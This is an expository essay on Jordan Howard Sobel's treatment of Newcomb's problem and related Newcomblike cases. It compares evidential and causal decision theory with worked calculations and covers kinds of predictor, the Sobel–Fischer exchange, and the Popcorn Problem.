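# Sobel on Newcomblike problems: kinds of predictor and what causal decision theory recommends

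## Newcomb's problem and Sobel's wider class of cases

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results of the options are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. You know all of this.

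Jordan Howard Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, defended taking both boxes. Much of his work concerns the wider class of Newcomblike problems. In these problems, an act is evidence for a state of the world that it does not cause, so evidential and causal theories of rational choice can disagree about what to do.

The original predictor is very good but not perfect. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being that has often predicted their choices correctly, has never to their knowledge got one wrong, and has a good record with similar people in the same situation. The reader concludes that the being's forecast is "almost certainly" right this time too. A mistake remains possible, and a sensible agent gives it some small credence, that is, some degree of belief expressed as a probability. (Sobel treated predictors that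 are never wrong, or cannot be, as a topic of its own.)

### Two expected values

The payoffs are these:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. Let Cr(O | A) be your credence in an outcome O given that you do A, and V(O) the value of that outcome. The evidential value of A is the sum, over all the possible outcomes,

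EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O).

Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its best-known form, called this quantity the act's Desirability. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the example for an agent who is 99% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever option the agent takes, and who values money dollar for dollar:

EV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

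EV(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For an evidential theorist, the expected value of one-boxing is ninety times that of two-boxing, and it would still be higher with a much less reliable predictor. If the predictor's reliability is r, the expected value is 1,000,000r for one-boxing and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r for two-boxing. The first is larger whenever r exceeds 0.5005, so the evidential theorist is indifferent when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time and takes one box when it is more reliable than that. The threshold is this low only because the sum in the transparent box is small compared with the sum that may be in the opaque one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 75%.

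Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected result, using beliefs about what the act would bring about. Its simplest version swaps the conditional probability for a credence in a conditional sentence. With A > O for "if you did A, O would come about", the causal value is

U(A) = Σ Cr(A > O) × V(O).

Everything now depends on how to read the conditional. Causal theorists hold the past fixed while they vary the act. They reject the backtracking reading, on which a different choice today would have meant a different prediction yesterday. If the million is in the box, then, it would be there whichever option you took, and if it is not there, neither option would put it there. Let m be your credence that it is there:

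U(one box) = 1,000,000m

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly 1,000 for every m, so no degree of reliability can close the gap. The predictor's reliability appears in neither line, though it can affect m. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think it only 10% likely that you will take one box. Your credence in the million is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.108, and the causal values are 108,000 for one-boxing and 109,000 for two-boxing. If you are instead 90% sure that you will take one box, the values rise to 892,000 and 893,000, still 1,000 apart.

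### The dominance argument and what Sobel made of it

Many philosophers reach the same verdict without using probabilities. Your act makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is therefore the dominant act, meaning it gives a better result than every alternative in each state the act cannot influence, so you should take both boxes. The usual objection is that people who reason this way end up poorer than people who don't.

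The clause about influence matters, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning resembles the two-boxer's, but it fails because studying makes passing more likely. In Newcomb's problem, your choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, because the predictor has finished before you choose.

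Kment also gives a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If you could look inside the opaque box, you would want both boxes whatever you saw. You know this without looking, so it seems odd to refuse now what you know you would choose if you were better informed.

Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between two principles that had each seemed sound: choose the dominant act, and maximize expected utility. On this view, a two-boxer must at least sometimes abandon expected utility. Robert Stalnaker soon proposed avoiding the conflict by computing expected utility from the probabilities of conditionals, as in the second formula above, so that two-boxing maximizes it. He made the proposal in *Letter to David Lewis*, dated 21 May 1972 and published as Stalnaker (1980). He wrote that someone who one-boxes for the sake of the evidence changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay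 the same, and that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason. He added that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against getting the million. This is no reason for regret, because taking one box would have changed only the fair odds.

Stalnaker's letter also shows how the proposal is useful outside puzzles about predictors. He describes a man who is deciding whether to smoke and who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a genetic tendency to the nervousness that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking reflects both explanations. To decide, the man needs to know the probability that he would get cancer if he smoked, which reflects only the causal one.

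Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a 1978 paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, reprinted as Gibbard and Harper (1981). According to the reprint's abstract, an agent weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its utility as a means, and argued that the second is the genuine expected utility. Wolfgang Spohn dates the separation of causal from evidential theory to these years, and to this paper above all. Sobel was already working on rational choice. Armendt (1988), in *Conditional Preference and Causal Expected Utility*, cites an unpublished manuscript of Sobel's from 1978.

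In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) concludes from this history that the dominance of two-boxing is "incidental" once the dispute is between two kinds of expected utility, a point he thought others had missed. He argues that what matters is that causal theory prescribes a different act from evidential theory and that the causal act is "plainly rational which it can be without being dominant". His example is a cinema-goer who must decide whether to go out for popcorn that has probably sold out, a case in which no act is dominant.

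This matters because if dominance were essential, an evidential theorist could hope to rely on a defense that works only where some act is dominant. Sobel thinks some philosophers did rely on such defenses. He says that if cases without dominance had been promptly built and advertised, some of the best-known defenses of Jeffrey's theory would probably never have been tried. A one-boxer will not accept the word "plainly", at least for the original problem, where the rationality of taking both boxes is in dispute. But the theories disagree whether or not that word is accepted, and they can disagree even where no act is dominant.

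### The wider class

A Newcomblike problem doesn't need a predictor either. The agent needs a credence that links the act to a state, and Sobel notes that such credences can have very different bases. A common cause can provide one, as can similarity between two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the essential feature of Newcomb's problem as an inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not causally promote. It includes medical cases where one condition produces both a disease and an attractive habit, so that giving up the habit would be evidence of good health but would not improve it.

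The prisoner's dilemma is another case. Two prisoners must each decide, without contact, whether to confess. In Sobel's version, where the values are prison terms written as negative numbers, each gets −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and the other gets −10. Suppose one prisoner regards his own choice as nearly certain evidence of the other's. The Desirability of silence is then close to −1 and that of confessing close to −4, so evidential theory recommends silence. Causal theory recommends confessing, which is better by 6 if the other confesses and by 1 if he does not.

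The payoffs alone do not make a prisoners' dilemma Newcomblike, because the disagreement arises only if the prisoner believes his choice is a clue to the other prisoner's. In the abstract of *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel states that some but not all prisoners' dilemmas are side-by-side Newcomb problems, and that some but not all versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas. For a version of Newcomb's problem to be a prisoners' dilemma, the predictor must also have preferences, and both the predictor and the chooser must prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

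According to its abstract on PhilArchive, a 1991 paper by Sobel extends the class to third-person and non-action problems, in which causal and evidential maximizers differ over what to hope for. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Newcomblike decision problems*, defines the class differently, counting any case in which your choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the act's direct physical consequences. He suggests voting as perhaps the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who think as you do.

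Sobel wrote about these cases and their predictors for more than a decade. He published "Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem" in 1985, "Metatickles and Ratificationism" in 1986 and "Infallible Predictors" in 1988. "Newcomblike Problems" followed in 1990 in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy* (pp. 224–255), according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Jordan Howard Sobel*. Its purpose is clear from its place in the collection *Taking Chances* (Sobel 1994), where, as chapter 2, it opens the part called "Problems for Evidential Decision Theory", ahead of the essays on prisoners' dilemmas and infallible predictors. It may have grown out of "Newcomb-like Problems for Jeffrey's Logic of Decision", a paper Sobel mentioned in 1986 that dealt with the charge that such problems are incoherent or irrelevant. He returned to predicted choices in the second chapter of *Puzzles for the Will*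 (1998), where he again argued for taking both boxes, as Fischer reports in *Critical Notice* (2001).

### Sobel's causal conditional

Sobel's own formula for expected utility differs from Stalnaker's in one respect, and the difference has caused trouble. He sums over whole possible worlds, complete ways for things to go, and uses a special conditional that he calls "causal" or "practical". In the simplified form given by Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, which leaves chance aside, the formula is

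EU(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ w) × V(w).

Here A □→ B is true if and only if either B already holds and would still hold if A did, or B does not hold and A would cause it to. An ordinary counterfactual does not require A to cause B in the second case. Applying this account of worlds to the boxes in Newcomb's problem requires a further result, which Sobel (1991) provides in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory*. For a suitable division of the circumstances, such as whether the million is in the box, an option's utility follows from its utilities in conjunction with each circumstance.

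The causal requirement has some appeal, as a case that Schwarz takes from Cian Dorr shows. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic system of laws, and the system is true. He is fairly sure that he will not give $1,000 to charity. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank did give the money, some small violation of those laws would have occurred, and he would have spent his life on a mistake. Stalnaker's formula absurdly counts this against donating. Sobel's conditional does not when it is applied to single outcomes, because the falsity of the laws would not be an effect of the donation.

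However, a formula that admits only effects leaves out too much. Suppose Frank simply cares about speaking the truth. Whether a remark is true is not usually an effect of making it, so the formula would treat his concern as irrelevant to what he should say.

Schwarz poses a dilemma for Sobel's official definition, which sums over worlds. If there are no worlds w for which the ordinary conditional A > w is true and Sobel's A □→ w is false, the causal requirement is redundant, and Sobel's theory is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper already had. If there are such worlds, and an agent gives credence to situations of that kind, the weights in Sobel's formula sum to less than one. The missing weight then acts like an extra outcome with utility zero, which pulls the expected utility toward zero. For example, if an agent cares only about doing A, and assigns 1 to every world where he does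 it and 0 to the rest, A should have an expected utility of 1, but Sobel's formula gives less.

How serious this problem is depends on how strictly one reads "causal consequence". Most of what happens in any world, including everything before the act, is not a consequence of the act. If a whole world therefore never counts as a consequence, A □→ w holds only where you actually do A and w is the actual world. The expected utility of A is then its evidential value multiplied by your credence that you will do A. If you could choose between $1 and 50 cents, and were 90% sure that you would take the 50 cents, the dollar would score 0.10 and the 50 cents 0.45. In Newcomb's problem, with a 99% reliable predictor and a credence p that you will take one box, one-boxing would score 990,000p and two-boxing 11,000(1 − p). One-boxing would win once p passed about 1.1%, contrary to what Sobel wanted.

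Schwarz concludes that Sobel cannot have meant this. He suspects that Sobel did not see the causal clause as strengthening the ordinary counterfactual, and mentioned it only to indicate which reading of the English conditional he had in mind. Schwarz thinks there is no such reading, because it would make "if A were the case, A would be the case" false whenever A is false, barring causal loops. The charitable interpretation drops the clause and keeps the conditional. In Newcomb's problem, Sobel's theory then gives the familiar values of 1,000,000m and 1,000,000m + 1,000.

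## Predictors that are never wrong and predictors that cannot be wrong

In causal decision theory, two-boxing keeps its $1,000 advantage however reliable the predictor is. A perfect predictor seems to threaten this result, because nobody who faces one ever leaves with $1,001,000, but whether it does depends on what "perfect" means. Fischer (2001) calls a predictor inerrant if it is always right but could have been wrong, and infallible if there is no possible world in which it is wrong. Sobel discusses unusual predictors in several works.

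### A predictor that is never wrong

Suppose you are certain that the forecast is right, so you are sure you will not end up with $1,001,000 or with nothing. Causal decision theory still takes those outcomes into account and recommends taking both boxes, because it evaluates each act by what that act would get you given what is already in the box. If the million is there, taking both boxes would get you $1,001,000. The predictor would then have been wrong, which is possible for an inerrant predictor, one that never errs but could.

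Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives a simpler case in which the two theories disagree. Two boxes each contain $100 if the forecast was that you would take the left one, and $10 if it was that you would take the right one. You are certain that the forecast is accurate. Evidential theory values the left box at $100 and the right at $10. Causal theory values them equally, because both contain the same amount whatever the forecast was. Gallow thinks people are drawn to the left box because they confuse control over what they believe is in the boxes with control over what is in them. A friend who follows evidential theory would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. If you could see $100 in both, you would think the friend was wasting the money.

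Two-boxers often answer the complaint that they end up poorer by saying that they never had an opportunity to make more. Ahmed objects to this defense using Frankfurt cases, in which an agent acts willingly but a hidden mechanism would block any alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts what advocates of those cases typically claim about the agent's lost opportunities cannot also use the two-boxers' defense.

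Some people who would take both boxes from a very reliable predictor are tempted to take only one when they are certain the prediction is correct. Arif Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that treating the two cases differently is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. (By "infallible" Ahmed means certainly correct in fact, which Fischer calls "inerrant".) Neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives a reason to switch. As reliability rises from 99% to 100%, the evidential value of one-boxing rises from 990,000 to 1,000,000 and that of two-boxing falls from 11,000 to 1,000, while the causal advantage of two-boxing stays at 1,000. But this counts only against switching. An evidentialist can argue from one-boxing under certainty to one-boxing at 99%, and a causal theorist can argue from two-boxing at 99% to two-boxing under certainty.

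A perfect predictor may be impossible, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sets it aside for that reason. The paper also reports, citing Wolpert and Benford, that Newcomb himself did not insist on perfection. However, decision theory requires only that the agent believe there is a predictor. Schwarz points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that you face Newcomb's problem as long as you believe that someone has predicted your choice.

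### A predictor that cannot be wrong

Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) belongs to a dispute about whether causal decision theory can handle cases where some outcomes are impossible. Teddy Seidenfeld worried in 1984 that the theory might recommend betting on the impossible. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) lists Sobel's paper among the responses. Kment cites it when discussing the temptation to take one box if you are certain that the prediction is right. Neither citation gives the paper's conclusion, and we can't assume that Sobel already held the view he defended against Fischer ten years later.

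What causal decision theory recommends depends on what you would get if you took one box and what you would get if you took both. If we hold the past fixed, taking both boxes still gets you $1,000 more than taking one. But if we allow backtracking counterfactuals, you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and only $1,000 by taking both.

It is harder to hold the past fixed for an infallible predictor than for an inerrant one. Suppose the predictor forecast that you would take one box. A world with that forecast in which you take both boxes is impossible, because the predictor would be wrong in it. On the usual account, a counterfactual is about the nearest possible worlds where its if-clause is true. The nearest world in which you take both boxes must therefore have a different past, so the backtracking answer follows even if the causal theorist wants to avoid it.

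The theorist can resist in two ways. If the laws of nature alone guarantee the predictor's success, the theorist can adopt David Lewis's view that the nearest worlds may contain a small violation of those laws, and so hold the past fixed. If the guarantee is stronger than that, the theorist could appeal to impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Williamson and Sandgren take this idea from Daniel Nolan and apply it to bets on deterministic laws. They hold both the past and the laws fixed while an agent does something that the two together rule out. Applying the idea here means reasoning about what would happen if a predictor that cannot fail did fail, which many people will find hard to accept.

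Terence Horgan defends backtracking in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is fallible. As Fischer presents the dispute, Lewis and Horgan can agree that counterfactuals are vague and that context determines how to make them precise. Normally we hold the past fixed. Lewis thinks we should do so in Newcomb's problem too, while Horgan thinks the problem is one of the special contexts in which we should not. Fischer calls this a standoff because it is hard to see how either could argue decisively for his own reading.

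One way to assess each reading is to look at the advice it gives in other cases. Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who believes in determinism, is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and must endorse or deny in print the claim that it was. If the past would have been different had the scientist acted differently, causal decision theory permits a denial, which is absurd. This counts against a general rule that lets the past vary with the act. Horgan could reply that his rule is only for special contexts.

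### Sobel's exchange with Fischer

Fischer tries to resolve the standoff with an argument that uses no counterfactuals. He holds that an agent can do only what extends the actual past, so the reasons that matter in deliberation are those that hold in worlds with that past. If the predictor is inerrant, taking one box and taking both would each extend the actual past. The million is therefore either present in every world you can bring about or absent from all of them, and in either case you are $1,000 richer if you take both boxes. Fischer concludes that you should take both, and Sobel agrees.

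If a predictor cannot be wrong, the past can continue in only one way, with you doing what was predicted. Fischer says the usual statement of the puzzle is then incoherent, because it assumes that you can either take one box or take both. In a revised puzzle, you know that only one of these acts is possible but not which, and Fischer thinks it is rational to take one box.

In *Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel calls this view "doubly strange". First, it is strange to speak of a rational choice where, by hypothesis, there is no choice. An agent who is sure of having only one possible act can wonder what they will do, but they have no problem about what to do. Sobel compares them to someone in a room with two doors and a prize behind each, who is certain that one door is sealed shut. This person cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, but can only wonder which one will open and hope that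 it leads to the better prize.

Sobel's second complaint is that Fischer's principle doesn't support Fischer's conclusion. If whatever you do is the only thing you could have done, then it is rational by default, whether you take one box or two. Fischer notes that this would still leave a difference between the two kinds of predictor, though not the one he proposed. (Fischer had also found a hint of his own distinction in Nozick. Sobel pointed out that Nozick never compared the two predictors, and Fischer accepted the correction.)

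Fischer replies to the first complaint that making a choice, unlike having one, doesn't require alternatives. Perhaps you can't deliberate about which door to leave by, but you can deliberate about which door to choose, by weighing the reasons for each and deciding which door the best reasons support. Fischer admits that this departs from the common-sense assumption that deliberation requires alternatives. Sobel had already expressed "extreme skepticism" in the book about any attempt to do without alternatives.

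Fischer answers the second complaint by considering each possible forecast. If the predictor forecast two-boxing, you can only take two boxes, and that is your best available option. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, the same is true of taking one box. So there is no dominance argument for either act. You don't know which act is closed to you, and you are far better off in the world where you take one box. Fischer concludes that your reasons favor choosing one box, even though you may be unable to.

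The first reply has some force. An agent who doesn't know which act is open still has something to think about, and Kment makes a similar point when he asks whether the past might determine an act by determining that you genuinely decide on it. The second reply is less convincing. Fischer's principle admits only reasons from worlds that extend the actual past, but his last step compares two worlds, and only one of them extends it. The comparison shows which forecast to hope for, just as Sobel's prisoner of the two doors hopes for the better prize. An evidential theorist can treat that as a reason to act, but it is less clear that Fischer can, since he takes two boxes from the inerrant predictor on the ground that only accessible worlds count.

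Sobel's "no decision" answer applies only to an agent who is certain of having just one possible act. James Joyce extends a similar idea to agents who are merely confident of this, and says that they should evaluate their options on the assumption that determinism is false. Kment's counterexample is a choice between two bets. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, an agent who is almost sure that determinism is true would ignore that possibility and bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

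### Kment's division by what settles the act

Kment thinks the important question is whether you believe that facts your decision doesn't affect, such as the past and the laws of nature, already settle what you will do. His argument starts from a bet of Ahmed's. You are certain of determinism and can raise your arm or keep it down. Raising it wins $10 if yesterday's state of the world and the laws guaranteed that you would keep it down, and otherwise loses $1. Keeping it down wins $1 if they guaranteed that you would keep it down, and otherwise loses $10. Raising it is $9 better in each case, so standard causal theory recommends it, even though you know that anyone who raises an arm loses $1 and anyone who doesn't wins $1. A causal theorist can reply, as a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* explains, that someone who loses $1 by raising an arm would have lost $10 by keeping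 it down. The review likens the case to Newcomb's problem with an inerrant predictor.

Kment sides with Ahmed about the bet. His remedy is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts your decision doesn't affect. If you are certain that those facts settle your act, then assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them amounts to assuming that you will one-box, and the calculation becomes the evidential one. If you are certain that they leave both acts open, the assumption adds nothing and you get the ordinary causal values. The verdicts are:

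- You are certain that unaffected facts settle your act: take one box, whether or not you are also certain that the forecast is correct.
- You are certain that they do not settle it: take both boxes.
- You are certain of neither: use a weighted average of the evidential and causal values, so the answer depends on your credences.

For the uncertain agent, a worked example shows how little it takes to change the answer. Let the predictor be 99% reliable and one-boxing as likely as two-boxing, whether or not unaffected facts settle the act. Kment's formula then gives these values:

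| Credence that unaffected facts settle the act | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1% | 502,462 | 498,538 |
| 50% | 663,333 | 337,667 |
| 100% | 990,000 | 11,000 |

On these assumptions, Kment's theory recommends two-boxing only to agents who are nearly sure that the past and the laws leave the matter open. One-boxing becomes the better choice at a credence of about 0.2% that they settle it. Sobel's recommendation to two-box against an inerrant predictor would therefore hold for few agents.

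Kment considers an objection that he credits to Seidenfeld and Ahmed. Suppose you become certain that the past and the laws fix a 99% chance of one act or the other, then a 99.9% chance, then 99.99%. The values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at 500,000 and 501,000. But when you become certain that these facts settle the act completely, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment answers that the relevant credences jump as well: your credence in the million, on the assumption that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts, goes from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump only to someone who already accepts that assumption as the right starting point for evaluating an act. Still, not everything in the theory depends on the last step to certainty, since the values in the table change smoothly as your credence rises.

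Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to keep more of causal theory. Their agent gives no weight to outcomes that she knows would require a breach of the actual laws. If the laws guarantee the predictor's success, this rule would appear to remove the $1,001,000 and $0 outcomes, leaving $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. That result would be unwelcome to them because, according to Solomon in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, they hope to recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon doubts that they can.

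### Forecasts that the choice causes

In the cases so far, your choice has not caused the forecast. But a time traveller or an oracle might forecast your choice by perceiving it. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event that is caused by that event. If a predictor uses foreknowledge to fill the box, your choice helps to cause what is in it, and causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Sobel's conditional needs no change to give this result, because if you took one box, the million would be there as a causal consequence. Two-boxing is no longer dominant, and each option's causal value equals its evidential value.

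A slight suspicion of backward causation is enough to change the recommendation. Let q be your credence that your choice causes the forecast, and suppose the predictor is 99% reliable if it does. The causal value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is then 980,000q − 1,000, which is positive once q exceeds about 0.1%. Kment's version of the problem stipulates that there is no backward causation. Without such a stipulation, a causal theorist can recommend two-boxing only to people who are at least about 99.9% sure that their choice does not cause the forecast.

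Foreknowledge alone doesn't have this effect, as another of Gallow's cases shows. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister, with a toy in one and coal in the other. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them. An oracle with foreknowledge tells you that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. Santa filled the gifts without any influence from you, so putting the sticker on your own gift would do nothing to put the toy there, tempting as it is. Your choice helps to cause what the oracle says but not what is in the gifts, so if you care only about who gets the toy, causal decision theory ranks the two choices equally. For foreknowledge to have the effect in Newcomb's problem, the money itself has to depend on what the predictor foresees.

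Sobel came close to describing this kind of predictor when he wrote about God. He suggested that God might apprehend future facts directly, instead of having beliefs that represent them, in which case foreknowledge would not threaten our ability to do otherwise. Fischer objects that this would require backward causation on a huge scale, with every event affecting God's mind at all earlier times. If Fischer is right about what this requires, and if God fills the box on the basis of what he apprehends, you face an infallible predictor and still have a real choice. Causal theory would then recommend taking one box, without appealing to backtracking counterfactuals.

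### Predictors with preferences

Whether a version of Newcomb's problem is also a prisoners' dilemma depends on what the predictor wants. Your payoffs already have the order a prisoners' dilemma requires, and the predictor's preferences must mirror them. For example, a rich predictor might prefer to keep the million but be willing to give up even more than that to see you leave the $1,000 behind. The table gives your winnings, then the predictor's ranking of the result.

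| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000; second | $0; first |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000; fourth | $1,000; third |

You and the predictor each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet you both prefer the outcome where the box is filled and you take only that box to the one where it is empty and you take both. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, as long as your choice does not influence the predictor's. These preferences can lower your credence that the million is there, but that reduces the causal value of both options by the same amount.

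They can also undo the conflict between the theories. A predictor who reasoned as causal theorists do would leave the box empty whatever it foresaw. If you knew that, your choice would give you no evidence about what was in the box, and evidential theory would also recommend taking both boxes. For the game to be Newcomblike, you must believe that the predictor will fill the box if it foresees one-boxing, even at a cost to itself. Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's book, reports that versions of the prisoner's dilemma are the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts. Schwarz doesn't find either theory's advice obviously wrong in these cases.

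## Cases with no dominant act: popcorn and Samarra

The evidential theorist Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, provided the agent knows enough about their own beliefs and desires. Sobel regarded the dominance of two-boxing as incidental, and replied with a case in which no act is dominant.

### Eells's metatickle defense

Suppose your left little finger tingles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once you know whether it is tingling, your choice gives you no further evidence about the million. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this example to explain what philosophers call a tickle. Few people have such a signal, but Eells thought a rational agent always has a metatickle, which has the same effect. A metatickle is the agent's knowledge of their own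 beliefs, desires and inclinations.

His reasoning starts from the idea that the forecast and the choice have a common cause, such as a character trait that the predictor detected. Eells assumes that this cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through what the agent believes and wants. Let C be the common cause, A an act, and T a full description of your beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Given T, the presence of C makes no difference to how likely you are to do A:

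Cr(A | T & C) = Cr(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so once you know T, doing A is no evidence about C. Nor is it evidence about a state S that C explains, such as the presence of the million:

Cr(S | A & T) = Cr(S | T)

Eells also described how an agent could reach this point. She calculates the Desirability of each act and notices that she now leans toward one of them. This leaning is evidence about herself, so she revises her credences and calculates again, which may change the leaning. She continues until her credences, Desirabilities and inclinations stop changing. Eells claimed that by then she has already taken account of any evidence the act itself could give her about states it doesn't cause.

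In Newcomb's problem, your credence that the million is in the box is then the same number m whichever act you suppose you will perform. The Desirability of one-boxing is 1,000,000m and that of two-boxing is 1,000,000m + 1,000, which are also their causal values. You don't need to know what m will be after deliberation, because two-boxing is dominant and has the higher Desirability at every value of m.

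The defense works only if the agent has a good deal of self-knowledge. David Lewis accepted that it works for fully rational agents, but thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Sobel accepts Eells's whole process, including the independence at the end, and objects only to the last step. If no act is dominant, the best act depends on m, and deliberation may settle on the wrong m.

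### The Popcorn Problem

You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so you have decided to stay in your seat. You also believe that when there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes the word POPCORN!!! too quickly for you to consciously notice. You think you are so suggestible that you will almost certainly go if the signal moves you to and stay if it doesn't. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, and staying a nearly certain sign that there is none.

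In Sobel's second version, the credences are the same, but the manager is a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn to sell as much and waste as little as possible.

Sobel describes the values and probabilities only roughly ("very good", "nearly 1"), so the following figures are illustrative. Each cell gives your credence in the combination, then its value to you.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
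| Go | 0.0095; 10 | 0.0005; −10 |
| Stay | 0.0005; −2 | 0.9895; 0 |

Your credence in popcorn is 1% overall, but 95% given that you go and about 0.05% given that you stay. The values are:

EV(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

EV(stay) ≈ 0.0005 × (−2) ≈ −0.001

U(go) = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.8

U(stay) = 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02

Evidential theory recommends going and causal theory recommends staying. Sobel thinks staying is plainly right, because you are nearly sure there is nothing to buy.

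Suppose you are an evidential maximizer who deliberates as Eells proposed. Your first calculation favors going. You know that you do what evidential theory recommends, so you become more confident that you will go. Because you take going as a sign of popcorn, you also become more confident that there is popcorn. The next table shows the effect, with the conditional credences held fixed for simplicity.

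| Credence that you will go | Credence in popcorn | U(go) | U(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −9.8 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 48% | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| 99% | 94% | 8.8 | −1.9 |

The evidential value of going stays at 9 throughout, so nothing shifts you back toward staying. If Eells is right that the evidential link between act and state disappears at the end of deliberation, you will then be nearly sure that there is popcorn whether you go or not. Even causal theory, applied to those final credences, recommends going. The two theories then agree on going, which Sobel considers irrational. You began nearly sure that the popcorn had sold out, and you have since learned only the results of your own calculations. A causal maximizer who starts with the same credences becomes more confident of staying and does stay.

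### Eells's reply and models of deliberation

Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989) that the case is not a counterexample to either evidential theory or the theory of how probabilities change during deliberation. Sobel still maintained, in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), that even ideal evidential and causal maximizers would act differently in some problems without a dominant act.

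An evidentialist can respond to each version. With the subliminal signal, you can notice that your inclination to go came from a calculation, which makes it poor evidence that the screen is flashing anything. If you discount it, your credence in popcorn remains near 1% and evidential theory itself recommends staying. But Sobel stipulated that you are nearly sure you will go only if the signal moves you, and this response requires you to give up that belief partway through deliberating.

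The answer doesn't carry over to the manager, who could have foreseen the calculation. But in the manager's case it is less clear that staying is rational. If the manager predicts as well as you believe, people whose reasoning leads them to go to the lobby usually find popcorn there. Even causal theory would recommend going if you started out more than about 48% sure that you would go. The manager's version is therefore a weaker counterexample than Sobel's confident verdict suggests, and whether you accept it will probably depend on what you already think about Newcomb's problem.

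Eells's process had already run into trouble over Newcomb's problem some years before this exchange. As Huttegger recounts, Brian Skyrms built a model in the early 1980s in which you grow more confident of whichever act currently has the higher Desirability, and the evidential link between act and million weakens as you approach certainty about either act. An agent who begins undecided moves toward one-boxing, which weakens the link until the two acts tie. With the usual sums, this happens when the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Deliberation stops there, with the agent nearly but not completely sure of taking one box.

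Eells responded in 1984 by adding an urgency to act, which makes an agent avoid indecision as time runs out. Huttegger objects that this is really a new decision theory, since an agent's haste is not part of the preferences that evidential theory works with. In his own, much later model, the agent keeps reflecting when the acts tie, so the link keeps fading and the agent comes to prefer two-boxing, eventually becoming certain of taking both boxes. The link may not fade far enough for this result if the agent believes that the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that reflection can't reveal. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't act with integrity, which would mean acting purely on its credences, utilities and decision rule.

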